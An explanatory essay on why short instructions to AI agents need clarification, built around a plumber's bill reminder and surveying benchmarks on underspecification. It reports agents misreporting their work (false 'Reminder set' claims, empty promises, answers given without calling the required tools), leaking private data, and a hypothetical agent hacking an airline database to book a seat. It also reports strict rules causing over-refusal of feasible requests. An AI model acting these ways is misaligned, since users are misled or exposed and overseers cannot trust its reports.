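# Why short instructions to AI agents need clarification: the case of "send a reminder"

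## What an agent needs from an instruction

An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a large language model, that can act through tools such as email, calendars or code as well as answer in text. People tend to give agents short instructions in everyday language. A short request can be clear to the person who makes it and still leave some decisions open, so the agent has to guess or ask. Researchers call this gap underspecification, and they call the dialogue that may close it clarification.

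Suppose a self-employed plumber has an agent with access to his email, calendar and accounts. He owes money to a supplier, and several customers owe money to him. He tells the agent, "send a reminder about the bill." The agent could make at least two mistakes. If he wanted it to chase a customer and it puts a note in his own calendar, the invoice stays unpaid while he thinks the customer has been reminded. If he wanted a note to himself and it emails a customer, someone who may have paid weeks ago receives a demand for money. He can delete a calendar entry, but he can't take back an email that the customer has read.

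The *instruction* is the words the user gives the agent. The *intent* is the outcome the user wants, including limits he did not state. The plumber, for example, would never think to add that the agent mustn't threaten anyone with court. A *specification* is a description detailed enough to settle which actions and outcomes count as correct. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs agents on incomplete task descriptions, divides a full specification into goal, context and constraints. The goal covers the final state and whatever the agent has to deliver. The context is the people, inputs and operational details that the work depends on. The constraints govern which actions the agent may take, whose approval it needs and what it must leave intact. The plumber's six words give only part of the goal and almost none of the context or constraints. His full goal might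 be that one particular customer gets a polite email today about one particular invoice. The context would then include her address and the amount, and a constraint might be that the agent writes to nobody else.

An instruction is *underspecified* when it fits several courses of action and the user would accept only some of them. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) points out that a request that leaves too much open in one context may be specific enough in another. If the accounts showed a single overdue customer invoice and no debts of the plumber's own, the same six words would leave the agent far less to guess. The user also doesn't have to say everything in the first sentence. They can convey goals and preferences before the agent starts, correct it while it works, and tell it afterwards what to do differently next time.

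### From a sentence to a tool call

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which Google's *MCP Reference* defines as functions that a server exposes to a model so that it can act in the real world. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to such functions.) Anthropic's *define tools*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes how to connect them. The developer gives each tool a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which lists the tool's fields and marks the mandatory ones. Anthropic's software inserts these definitions into the model's prompt. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a small structured block containing the tool's name and a value for each field it fills. Ordinary software then runs the tool with those values and returns the result to the model, which decides on the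 next step.

Anthropic's example is a weather tool with one required field, the location. When the user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model fills in "San Francisco, CA", although the user never mentioned California. Nobody would object to that inference, but the model makes the same kind of inference when it takes "the bill" to mean one customer's invoice.

The plumber's request could end in a calendar entry or an email. Google offers agents a tool that creates calendar events, which it documents in Google's *MCP Tools Reference* for Calendar, and one that creates email drafts, which it documents in Google's *MCP Tools Reference* for Gmail. Arcade, a vendor of tools for agents, has one that sends the email outright. Their mandatory fields differ a good deal:

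| Action | Fields the call must contain | What the plumber's sentence supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Create a calendar event | Title, start time, end time | Words for a title |
| Add a custom reminder to that event | Delivery method (email or pop-up), minutes in advance | Nothing |
| Create an email draft | None | Words for a subject line |
| Send an email | Recipient, subject, body | Words for a subject line |

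The agent has to find or invent any mandatory value the sentence lacks. For optional fields, the tool has defaults, which apply when the call doesn't specify a value. By default, Google's calendar tool puts the event in the user's primary calendar, marks the time as busy, attaches that calendar's usual reminders and emails a notification to all attendees. The notification could hurt the plumber. If the agent lists the customer as an attendee, which is an understandable reading of "send", the private note becomes a message to her, even though the agent never separately decided to write to her.

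Google's *Events* documents the ordinary programming interface for the same calendar, which has a different default. The interface does not notify guests unless the caller requests it, though Google warns that some emails may be sent anyway. It also requires only a start and an end, not a title. So what an agent must supply, and what happens if it supplies nothing, depends partly on which version of a tool somebody connected, and the plumber has no reason to know about these differences.

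"Required" in these documents means only that the call won't run without the field. The Gmail tool will create a draft with no recipient, subject or text. If a recipient is included, it must be a plain email address, but any customer's address meets that requirement. Anthropic offers developers a strict setting that guarantees the model's inputs match the schema, but a well-formed address for the wrong customer also matches. More importantly, none of these tools has a field for whose bill it is, or for whether the plumber owes the money or is waiting to be paid, so a call can have every field filled and still be based on a wrong answer to those questions.

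### Voice assistants asked, language models fill in

The voice assistants of the 2010s worked from fixed forms. Designers wrote a set of commands in advance and gave each one a list of fields. (They called the commands "intents", a narrower sense of the word than the one used here, and the fields "slots".) The software matched the user's sentence to a command, pulled out whatever values it could find, and played a scripted question for each mandatory field that was still empty. "Remind me about the bill" would match the reminder command but contains no time, so the assistant would ask for one. If a sentence matched no command, the assistant apologised and did nothing.

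This was rigid and often irritating, but an empty mandatory field stopped the action, and the scripted question showed how the software had interpreted the instruction. If the plumber hears "When should I remind you?", he knows at once that the assistant has misinterpreted a reminder meant for a customer. If he hears "Who should I send it to?", he knows it is about to message someone. The software could still pick the wrong form, but as long as a field was empty, it could hardly do so without the user noticing.

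A language-model agent has no such stop unless somebody builds one. It can produce a plausible tool call for almost any sentence, choosing between the calendar and the email tool and filling in the missing values itself. In its developer documentation, Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 4.8 for ambiguous requests, saying that the model seeks clarification when needed, and warns that the smaller Haiku models may infer missing values. It also describes Opus as "much more likely" to notice that a required value is missing and ask for it, while Sonnet, a mid-sized model, may ask or may infer something reasonable. This is a vendor's advice about its own products and comes without figures, so it is at most evidence of a tendency.

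Developers can also prevent an agent from asking questions. One of Anthropic's settings forces the model to call a tool, and the model then writes no text before the call, even if explicitly told to. Under that setting, the plumber's agent cannot ask him a question first unless asking the user is itself one of the tools.

Noticing a missing value is not enough, because it only catches gaps in mandatory fields. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses a related cue, a failed tool call. It adds a component, the Clarifier, that asks the user a follow-up question when a call fails for lack of information. That should help when missing information causes an error, but if an email goes to the wrong customer, the tool still runs and reports success.

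*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts how agents that research a question and write up an answer respond to a vague query into three classes: the agent asks, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of having noticed. Stating an assumption is a decent compromise between asking and silently guessing in a written answer, since a reader who disagrees can discard the answer. It helps the plumber much less if the agent tells him its assumption after emailing the customer.

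### Misunderstanding, inability and disregard

When a reminder goes to the wrong person, or never goes at all, the agent may have misunderstood the plumber. It may also have understood him but been unable to do the job, for example because the accounts software rejected its login. Or it may have understood the limits he set and disregarded them. These failures can look alike from outside, but they need different remedies. Clarification addresses only misunderstanding, which is the subject here.

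A more capable agent still faces this problem. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a task can be ill-posed even when the assistant could carry out every reading of it. The plumber's agent may be able to write a faultless calendar note or email, but it still needs to find out which one he wants.

Disregard is harder to separate from misunderstanding. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* describes hypothetical agents that break into an airline's database to book a sold-out flight, or snoop a password to get into a calendar and schedule a meeting. If an agent knows that its user would never accept this and goes ahead, a clarifying question would not help, because the agent already understood the limit. But people don't normally tell an assistant not to hack an airline, and the action alone doesn't show whether the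 agent missed the unstated limit or ignored it. The same problem arises in *AM-Bench*, where Huang and colleagues score completion of the task separately from compliance with its limits, and check compliance against every constraint, including any that the agent never received. A violation can therefore come from ignorance, and calling it disregard requires knowing what information the agent had.

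Agents misunderstand instructions in different ways, and asking the user a question doesn't fix all of them. She and colleagues use "misalignment" for any action that departs from what the user intended, and they treat malicious behaviour as a separate concern. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent calls the tool that pays Daniel $30. The instruction was clear, but the agent chose the wrong tool. An agent can also choose the right tool and fill in values that neither the request nor the records support. Their remaining example is closer to the plumber's. The user tells the agent to "handle" a request, and the agent pays overdue tickets, although it could equally have rejected them, notified the user or asked. She and colleagues count this as clearly misaligned and think the agent should have shown the user the pending requests and asked what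 to do with them.

That verdict seems right for payments. The plumber's case is a different kind of problem from Daniel's $30. A more careful reader of English would not have paid Daniel, but even that reader couldn't tell which bill the plumber meant if neither his sentence nor his records contain the answer.

A badly worded instruction also differs from a badly chosen reward, although writers on AI safety discuss both as problems of specification. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) discusses the problem in training, where designers must write a mathematical objective that stands in for what they want. If the objective is a poor substitute, the system learns the wrong behaviour. In one well-known experiment, a boat in a racing video game learned to collect points by looping in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, and never finished the race. A developer who picks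 a bad reward builds the fault into the system before anyone uses it, and correcting it generally requires more training. The plumber's wording affects one errand, and he could correct it with one more sentence if the agent asks before sending anything.

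## What "send a reminder about the bill" leaves open

Before the agent can act on the plumber's instruction, it has to answer at least nine questions. An office manager who had worked for him for years might answer most of them without noticing. The agent has only the six words of the instruction and whatever it can find in his email, calendar and accounts.

| Question | Plausible answers | Harm of a wrong guess |
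|---|---|---|
| Who receives it? | The plumber; one customer; every customer with an overdue invoice | A private note goes out as a demand for money, or nobody chases the customer |
| Which bill? | The supplier's; the oldest unpaid invoice; the latest one | He pays the supplier late, or a customer with two weeks left to pay hears from him |
| When? | Now; tomorrow morning; on the due date; a week after it | A text wakes the customer at night, or his own note comes after the due date |
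| By what channel? | Email; text message; calendar entry | She never sees it, or a stranger who now has her old number does |
| In what words and tone? | A friendly nudge; a formal notice; a final demand | He loses a regular customer, or she doesn't take it seriously |
| Does it repeat? | Once; every week until she pays | She gets five emails about one leaking tap, or he forgets the bill again |
| What stops it? | Payment; a reply; a promise to pay on Friday; his say-so | The emails continue after she has paid or agreed a date |
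| What may the agent read or disclose? | The invoice; all the accounts; his whole mailbox | She learns what another customer owes, or that he is short of cash |
| What if the bill is paid, disputed or wrong? | Send it anyway; hold it and tell him; correct it | He demands money she doesn't owe, perhaps in the middle of an argument about the job |

The answers depend on one another. If the reminder is for the plumber himself, the tone hardly matters and a duplicate is only a nuisance, but if it is for a customer, a mistake in any row can lose the plumber money or goodwill.

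Users of ordinary invoicing software answer many of the same questions on a settings page. According to the user guide for the accounting program Reckon One, a business can create up to five reminders, each for a different time before, on or after the due date. The owner can copy in colleagues, change the wording, and exclude particular customers or invoices. Reminders go out only once he switches the feature on, and then they go to all customers for all future invoices, except those he has excluded. Astalty's *Invoice Reminders*, the guide to another product, describes standard settings that send reminders 1, 7 and 14 days after the due date, and only if the customer owes more than $5. A plumber who uses Reckon One can look up the settings he has chosen, but he has no such page for the choices his agent is about to make.

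The question about reading and disclosure is easy to miss, because people who write their own reminders don't need to ask it. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 agents in a simulated set of personal apps, using 117 scenarios in which the agent had to share some items and withhold others. The average agent disclosed something it should have withheld in 67.9% of scenarios. In one run, a user told Claude Opus 4.7, the agent with the lowest disclosure rate in the main test, to check his to-do list and send a colleague, Nora, a quick status update. It sent her all twelve items, including his errands to the vet and the dry-cleaner.

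Goel and Gurevych used an automated search to find scenarios that cause agents to make mistakes, so these rates are useful for comparing agents but don't estimate how often ordinary users suffer such leaks. Among agents that completed more than three-quarters of the tasks, the share of attempted tasks with a leak ranged from 14% to 98%, so an agent's ability to complete tasks is a poor guide to whether it will leak information. Three of the agents were also told to write down who the recipient was, and what was appropriate for that person, before composing the message. An agent that has first written "customer" has a reason to leave the supplier's bill out of the email. With this instruction, the average leak rate fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the agents completed more tasks.

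### Counting the courses of action

A small version of the problem is easy to count. Suppose the agent considers only five of the questions and a few answers to each:

- 2 recipients: the plumber or a customer
- 3 bills: the supplier's bill or one of two unpaid customer invoices
- 4 times: now, tomorrow morning, Friday, or a week from now
- 3 channels: email, text message or calendar entry
- 2 repetition rules: once, or weekly until somebody pays

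That gives 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 144 courses of action. The agent can rule out 24 of them, because reminding a customer about the plumber's debt to his supplier makes no sense. That leaves 120. The plumber might be happy with four of these: an email or a text to the right customer about the right invoice, sent once, either now or tomorrow morning.

An agent doesn't pick at random, and the accounts may make one invoice the obvious candidate. More importantly, the figure of 144 covers only the decisions someone thought to list. Three levels of tone would raise it to 432, and whether to attach the invoice would double that to 864. Nobody can say when the list is complete. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* argues that people typically can't state in advance everything that might matter to them and often leave out what seems obvious. So the plumber is especially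 likely to omit what he doesn't think of as a decision.

### A full specification and two surprises

Suppose he sits down and writes out everything he wants:

> Email Karen Doyle before 5 p.m. today about invoice 118. It is for $480 and was due last Friday. Use the address in her customer record and copy nobody in. Remind her of the amount and the due date, attach the invoice and ask her to pay by next Friday. Be friendly, and don't mention late fees, courts or anyone else's bill. To check the facts, you may read my accounts and my emails with Karen, but nothing else, and don't change any records. If the accounts show that she has paid, or if she has disputed the bill, or if the invoice doesn't match my quote, don't email her; tell me instead. Send the email once. If she hasn't paid a week from now, ask me before you write to her again.

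This instruction is more than twenty times as long as the original and answers all nine questions in the table. It also specifies which data the agent may open and what it may do there, as Huang and colleagues advise. Few people would write this much to have an agent send one short email.

Suppose that Karen paid by bank transfer an hour ago, and the payment hasn't reached the accounts. The agent checks them, finds the invoice unpaid and emails her, as instructed. The plumber wrote "if the accounts show that she has paid", but he meant "if she has paid". Reckon warns users that its program sends reminders for any invoice that nobody has marked as paid, so an owner who is slow with his bookkeeping should allow for the delay when he chooses the timing. In its standard email, Astalty asks anyone who has already paid to ignore the reminder, which makes the mistake less embarrassing but doesn't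 prevent it. Letting the agent look at the plumber's bank account would catch many recent payments, but he would have to loosen his rule about what it may read, and a transfer still in progress might not appear there either.

In the second case, Karen has died. Her invoice is unpaid, she hasn't disputed it, and it matches the quote, so the agent sends a friendly request for payment, which her family opens. Her son may have written to tell the plumber about her death, but he would have used his own address, and the agent has permission to read only the plumber's emails with Karen. Even if the agent learned of her death, it would have no instructions for what to do next, because the specification doesn't cover this case.

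PayPal made a similar mistake. The BBC's *PayPal told customer her death breached its rules* (2018) reports that the company wrote to a woman who had died of cancer, saying that her death had breached its rules and that it might take legal action. The letter put the debt at £3,240.72 and described the breach as "not capable of remedy" (South Carolina Public Radio, 2018). Her husband had told PayPal of her death and asked it to close the account. PayPal apologised and acknowledged that the letter was "insensitive". More information would not have helped, because PayPal already knew that she had died and gave her death as the reason for writing. To prevent the mistake, someone would have had to decide in advance that a death calls for a different letter, or notice the problem before this one was sent.

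eCFR's *Communications in connection with debt collection* sets out the US federal rule on how debt collectors may contact people, and it is far more thorough than the plumber's instruction. Unless the collector knows otherwise, any time before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. where the customer lives counts as inconvenient. A written request to stop ends nearly all contact. With a few exceptions, the collector may communicate about the debt only with the customer, the creditor, their lawyers, its own lawyer and credit-reporting agencies. The rule also covers the customer's death, after which the term "consumer" includes the executor or administrator of her estate.

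Even this rule needed more text. Under the official interpretation from the CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, anyone with authority to act for the estate counts as a personal representative, including people who sign affidavits to transfer the dead person's assets. The rule also relies on the collector's judgement, since it bans contact at any time that the collector "knows or should know is inconvenient". Its drafters could not have listed every such time. Similarly, the agent will have to use judgement however many lines the plumber adds to his specification.

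### What people leave out when they ask for reminders

The plumber example is invented, but in *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House*, Chan, Gharat and colleagues (2026) studied how real people compose reminders in everyday language. They built a chat assistant for smart homes, where sensors can detect events such as a door opening or a microwave running, and recruited 40 people in the United States to use it online. Each participant composed one reminder of their own choice and five for situations the researchers described, such as food forgotten in the microwave. After excluding seven sessions in which participants had used up their attempts, they had 233 reminders to analyse.

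The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, required each reminder to have a subject and a time. It asked for whatever was missing, one question at a time, then restated the whole reminder and waited for the participant to confirm it. Unless the participant said otherwise, the system set the reminder for that day and did not repeat it. Another step checked whether the sensors could detect the right moment, and the final step turned the request into a small program that would trigger the reminder.

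The missing detail was typically the time or event that should trigger the reminder. One participant typed only "To put my stove off". Others used phrases such as "around my bedtime", which left the system to work out when that was. The assistant usually got a complete request by asking questions, which took about four exchanges on average.

One of the situations resembles the plumber's. A daughter has left breakfast in the fridge for her mother, who often skips it, and doesn't want to wake her with a call. All the participants read the same description, but about half addressed the reminder to the mother, while others wrote one for the daughter. The recipient was not among the items the assistant had to collect, although a wrong guess would have sent the reminder to the wrong person.

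The questions also changed what people asked for. The assistant often asked whether a reminder was for "just this once, or every time", and participants tended to choose one of the two even if they needed something more conditional. The sensor check was a worse problem because it came after the participant had confirmed the reminder. Many people wanted a reminder about the stove before they left the house, but the system rejected this because it couldn't predict when they would leave. They often asked for a fixed time instead.

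In a second study, with 10 new participants and 60 reminders, Chan and colleagues gave the assistant a guide to what the sensors could detect so that it could offer workable options during the conversation. For example, it might ask whether to remind someone when the microwave finished or at a specific time. The share of reminders that became correct programs rose from 45.5% to 76.7%, and the average number of exchanges fell from 4.1 to 3.3. In the microwave situation, the system got 7 of 9 reminders right, compared with 4 of 31 before.

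That improvement can't all be credited to the better questions, because Chan and colleagues also switched to newer models, including GPT-5 for both the conversation and the programming, and rewrote the models' instructions. The second study was also small. In both studies, a program counted as correct if it matched what the participant wanted by the end of the chat, even if they had given up on their first idea. For one situation, a reminder to take supplements after dinner, fewer programs were correct than in the first study (only 4 of 9), partly because the system could detect that someone was eating but not which meal it was.

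Chan and colleagues advise designers to build up a request with the user through follow-up questions, asking only for what is necessary, instead of guessing all the missing parts at once. The questions should leave room for several interpretations and let the user discover what the system can do. Knowledge of the household should help the assistant understand the user without replacing his intent, and he should be able to see and reject its inferences. This seems sensible, though the two studies didn't test each piece of advice separately. For the plumber, it favours "Is this a note for you, or a message to a customer?" over "When should I remind you?", which takes the answer to the more important question for granted. (Whether any question is worth the interruption depends on its cost, which these studies didn't measure.)

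Participants in the first study gave the system an average usability score of about 80 out of 100, although fewer than half of their reminders became correct programs. They had little chance to notice the errors, because the assistant confirmed each reminder immediately, before another model had finished writing the program, and nobody waited to see whether the reminder would arrive.

### Promises the agent can't keep

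The plumber's long specification has another problem, which would matter even if Karen were alive and hadn't paid. It ends by telling the agent to come back to him in a week, but the agent may not be able to, because many chat assistants run only when the user writes to them.

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen et al., 2026) measures how often models go along with such assumptions. It defines an empty commitment as a promise to do something after the current exchange when nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry it out. The agent may promise to email Karen without having access to email, promise to act at a time when it won't be running, or promise that a colleague will call when it has no way to tell one. The paper also counts false claims, such as "Reminder set" when the agent had set nothing, and promises the agent could have kept if it had made the necessary tool call.

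They wrote or collected 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent or a summary to be ready tomorrow morning. They put these to four fairly small models with openly available weights, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, and varied the tools. In the basic condition, the models received no explanation of whether they would run again. The failure rates below combine empty promises, false claims and missing tool calls for a general-purpose assistant:

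| What the agent had | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass requests to human staff | 23.7% |

Without tools, 37.2% of replies contained an empty promise and another 8.7% claimed an action that never happened. The rates ranged from 35.5% for Qwen to 59.7% for Ministral. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of its replies without tools and made no false claims in any condition. It usually replied that it couldn't do what the user wanted. When Tang and colleagues added replies from a customer-support version of the assistant, the small models failed on 28% of reminder requests without tools, compared with 82% of requests to remember something for next time.

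These figures are somewhat uncertain. About half the requests came from templates, and the small models failed on 26% of the requests adapted from real voice-assistant commands. An automatic checker counted the failures using GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge, so that model was marking its own replies. Human annotators agreed with about 69% of a sample of the failures it flagged. If every disputed failure is dropped, the rate without tools is still at least 31.5%. Tang and colleagues found that such promises were very rare in chat logs from 2023 and 2024, because few people then asked a chatbot to do anything later. The problem grows as people start giving assistants errands like the plumber's.

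A scheduler helped a lot, but the small models still failed to make a tool call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one. That figure excludes replies that Tang and colleagues set aside because they were mainly asking for a missing detail. The study also checked only whether the agent had called a suitable tool, not what the call contained, so a reminder for the wrong day or about the wrong bill would have passed.

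Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. A short factual paragraph about what the agent could do between messages cut the failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0% when the agent had no tools, but made no difference when it had a scheduler. Strict instructions never to promise an unscheduled action removed most of the failures without tools. With a scheduler, the same instructions added 8.8 percentage points to the rate at which models refused requests they could have fulfilled. The third remedy ran the checker on each reply and had the model rewrite any that failed, which makes the reply honest but doesn't set the reminder. It reduced failures by 42.5 points without tools and by 12.5 points with a scheduler, where it added few refusals.

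Even an agent that keeps running may forget to ask about Karen's invoice next week, or ask at the wrong time, if it has to remember by itself. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) had agents work through a simulated week in which they carried on with one activity while deciding whether any postponed task was due. The best agent, based on GPT-5.4, scored 65.1% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed tasks and mistaken ones.

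The plumber can't fill this gap by writing a better instruction, because he may not know whether the agent can start again next week. He could specify the day and the hour and still get no reminder. If the agent can't start again, it needs to tell him now, because it won't be running next week.

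## Kinds of gap in an instruction and the errors each causes

Instructions can have four kinds of gap: ambiguity, vagueness, missing information and mistaken belief. The plumber leaves out information if he doesn't say which customer he means, and he may hold a mistaken belief if he assumes that his agent will still be running next week. Either gap can keep the reminder from reaching the right customer, but asking "Which customer?" fixes only the missing information.

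### Ambiguity, vagueness, missing information and mistaken belief

An instruction is *ambiguous* when its words have two or more readings. "Send a reminder about the bill from Monday" could mean that the bill is dated Monday, or that the reminders should start on Monday. An agent that picks the wrong reading carries out a coherent task that the user didn't want, and it may not mention the other reading. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which examines whether agents refrain from acting when they should, describes five cases in which a verb such as "finalize" could mean different operations. No model pointed out the ambiguity to the user. Sometimes a model happened to choose the less risky reading, which the paper calls "safety-by-luck".

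"The bill" is harder to classify when two customers have unpaid invoices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of someone with three sisters who says he is going to visit "one of my sisters". The phrase has a clear meaning but doesn't specify which sister. By that standard, "the bill" isn't ambiguous either, and the plumber has just omitted a detail. By contrast, Huang and colleagues in AM-Bench call information ambiguous if the instruction provides it in a form that allows several reasonable interpretations, and missing if the instruction doesn't provide it at all. Their distinction suits agents better, because the agent at least knows from "the bill" where to look.

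A *vague* instruction has one meaning but no sharp boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* links vagueness to borderline cases. If the plumber says "remind the customers who are well behind with their bills", a customer who is 90 days late qualifies and one who is a day late doesn't, but people could disagree about one who is 12 days late. The agent has to choose a cut-off. Its mistakes will often be smaller than with an ambiguous instruction, since any sensible cut-off treats the clear cases the same way.

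A word can also be both ambiguous and vague, as *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) notes. "Remind my big customers about their bills" could refer to those who owe the most or those who give him the most work. Once he has picked one, the agent still doesn't know how big is big enough. (The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science goes further and treats the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity.)

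*Missing information* is information that the task needs but the instruction doesn't give. "Send a reminder" leaves out the bill and the recipient. Context often fills such a gap, as when a diner orders filet mignon without having to ask for it to be cooked. When context doesn't fill the gap, the agent may invent a value. In *AgentAbstain*, Gemini 3 Flash filled one gap with "2020" without acknowledging any uncertainty. A model didn't stop even when missing information left an obvious grammatical hole in the instruction.

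"Give Karen a bit longer, then remind her about the bill" seems both vague and incomplete, because it indicates a delay but doesn't give the date that a calendar tool needs. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), a study of models that write code, uses "vagueness" for requirements that omit necessary details. One of its examples asks for the product of a number's digits without saying whether to use all of them. For 3526, multiplying every digit gives 180 and multiplying only the odd ones gives 15. The word "digits" is clear, so under the definitions above this is missing information. Whichever label applies, both programs run and one gives the wrong number.

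A *mistaken belief* is something untrue that the user assumes about the agent's situation, such as which tools it has, what it knows or what the records contain. When the plumber writes "Send Karen another reminder about the bill", he assumes that she has already had one. If she hasn't, an agent that believes him may open with "As we said in our last email" and confuse her. Even a precise instruction can have this fault. *BASIS* (2026), a benchmark for requests that rest on outdated or incorrect beliefs, points out that work on clarifying questions often treats the user as a reliable source of information. A user who is wrong about the facts may also answer a question wrongly.

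Models are not good at catching such errors. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites research finding that tool-calling models often accept a misinformed user's assertion. It also cites a finding that, when users requested an additional item, models made fewer unsupported tool calls if the user stated the assumption outright than if the user only implied it. For the plumber, that would mean saying "You've already sent Karen one reminder; send one more" instead of "send another". However, with the assumption stated, two of the three models also made fewer of the calls that the evidence did support.

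The belief may also be about what the agent can do. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested agents on tasks for which a critical tool was missing, and the agents often carried on anyway. In 91% of 100 such cases that the researchers checked by hand, the agent gave a final answer without calling any of the required tools. The models may have memorised some answers, because the tasks came from public datasets. But no model can have memorised the plumber's accounts, so an agent that carried on without access to them would have to make something up.

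"Send Karen the usual reminder about the bill" could have either of the last two kinds of gap. If the agent finds no saved reminder, only the text appears to be missing. But the plumber may believe the agent can see the template on his old laptop. If so, "What should the reminder say?" would puzzle him. Telling him "I can't find a saved reminder" would correct his belief and prompt him to supply the text.

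### Meeting the stated goal and missing the true one

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, use a formal definition of a misaligned goal. It comes from automated planning, which describes the world as a set of facts. Each action makes some facts true and others false. Let *I* be the facts at the start and *D* a description of the agent's available actions and their effects. Then *T*(π, *I*, *D*) is the set of facts that hold after the agent carries out a sequence of actions, π. Let *S* be the goal the user states and *G* the user's true goal, both of them sets of facts. The stated goal is misaligned with the true one if there is some π for which

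> *T*(π, *I*, *D*) ⊇ *S*, but *T*(π, *I*, *D*) ⊉ *G*

The symbol ⊇ means "contains", so the agent could do everything the user asked for and still leave out something the user wanted.

Their example is a bank's chatbot. A customer asks it to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule the payment for the end of the month and charge a credit card. The chatbot pays immediately and empties the customer's checking account, which triggers overdraft fees that the customer can't pay. *S* contains only the fact that the rent is paid. *G* also contains the facts that the payment happens at the end of the month and that it goes on the credit card, so the chatbot's plan satisfies *S* but not *G*.

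The definition requires only that such a plan exists, so the request would have been misaligned even if the chatbot had happened to satisfy the customer by using the credit card on the right day. Whether a request is misaligned also depends on what the agent can do. If the bank allowed rent payments only by credit card and only at the end of the month, the same request would not be misaligned. Similarly, the same six-word instruction from the plumber becomes riskier when someone connects an email tool to an agent that previously had only a calendar.

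The definition doesn't account for how likely the bad plan is or how much harm it would do, so it covers almost every short instruction that people give. It also treats each part of the goal as either true or false, which works for "Karen has received an email" but not very well for "the email is friendly".

The customer may have forgotten to mention the credit card, or may have assumed that the chatbot knew about it. Sikes and Sreedharan allow for both, so their example can involve missing information or a mistaken belief. The definition comes from *Goal Alignment* by Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), who argue that asking "Is that all you want?" is bound to fail if the user holds a mistaken belief, because what people omit reflects what they believe about the task. Someone who asks a robot for tea will never add that it should use water, because they can't imagine it using anything else.

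They propose using the plan the user has in mind. In their example, the user wants tea made with good leaves and tells the robot to fetch them with a ladder. The robot can't climb ladders, but the plan suggests that the quality of the leaves matters. The robot can't tell from the plan alone whether the user also cares about the ladder, so it may still need to ask. If the plumber said "look up Karen's number and text her from my phone", an agent with no access to his phone would at least learn that he wants to contact Karen, and probably soon.

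### Sorting the decisions about the bill

Huang and colleagues don't use these four kinds. In AM-Bench they sort gaps first by the part of the specification affected (goal, context or constraint) and then by whether the information is ambiguous or missing, which gives six cells. The nine questions behind "send a reminder about the bill" fit roughly as follows, with the question of who receives it split between two cells:

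| | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Whether a "reminder" is a note to himself or a message to a customer | Wording and tone; whether it repeats |
| Context | Which bill "the bill" is | Which customer, if any; the time; the channel |
| Constraint | Nothing | What the agent may read or disclose; what stops the reminders; what to do if the bill is paid, disputed or wrong |

Some of these placements are debatable. The time could belong to the goal if he needs Karen to hear from him today, or to the constraints if he wants to avoid waking her. The cell for ambiguous constraints is empty because the sentence mentions no limits. "Don't pester her" would fill it, since one follow-up email might or might not count as pestering. That phrase is vague in the sense above, but AM-Bench would classify it as ambiguous. AM-Bench has no separate cell for mistaken beliefs.

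### Twenty thousand runs with incomplete instructions

AM-Bench contains 48 practical tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder, transcribing audio and scheduling a meeting. Huang and colleagues adapted the tasks from two existing benchmarks, 28 from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 20 from Harness-Bench. They prepared a fully specified version of each task and six incomplete ones, one for each cell. They drafted the incomplete versions with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and reviewed them.

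An instruction's goal can be ambiguous or missing. In a file-counting task, the full version asks for the number of lines in a file, the ambiguous version asks for "a suitable summary" of it, and the version with a missing goal names the file but doesn't ask for anything. Context can be weakened in the same way. In a sales-report task, the full version names the authoritative source, the ambiguous version refers only to "available" sources, and the version with missing context gives no guidance on sources.

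Every task was run on five models: DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3. Each model was tested with four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw). A harness is the software that runs the model, supplies its context and carries out its tool calls. Each version was attempted three times, for a total of 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs.

A run succeeds if it is both complete and compliant. It is complete if it produces the intended result and takes the required steps, and compliant if it respects every constraint, including unstated ones. The table also gives the average number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes.

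| Version of the task | Complete | Compliant | Success | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106.9 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126.7 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181.1 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166.0 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125.9 |
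| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138.1 |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, goal gaps lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points. In some of those runs the agent stopped to ask what the user wanted, which is reasonable but counts as incomplete. In others it may have produced something usable but skipped a required step. Context gaps lowered completion by 51.3 points. They also added about 66,600 tokens per run, probably because the agents had to search for sources and compare them. Constraint gaps lowered compliance by 73.0 points but completion by only 2.1.

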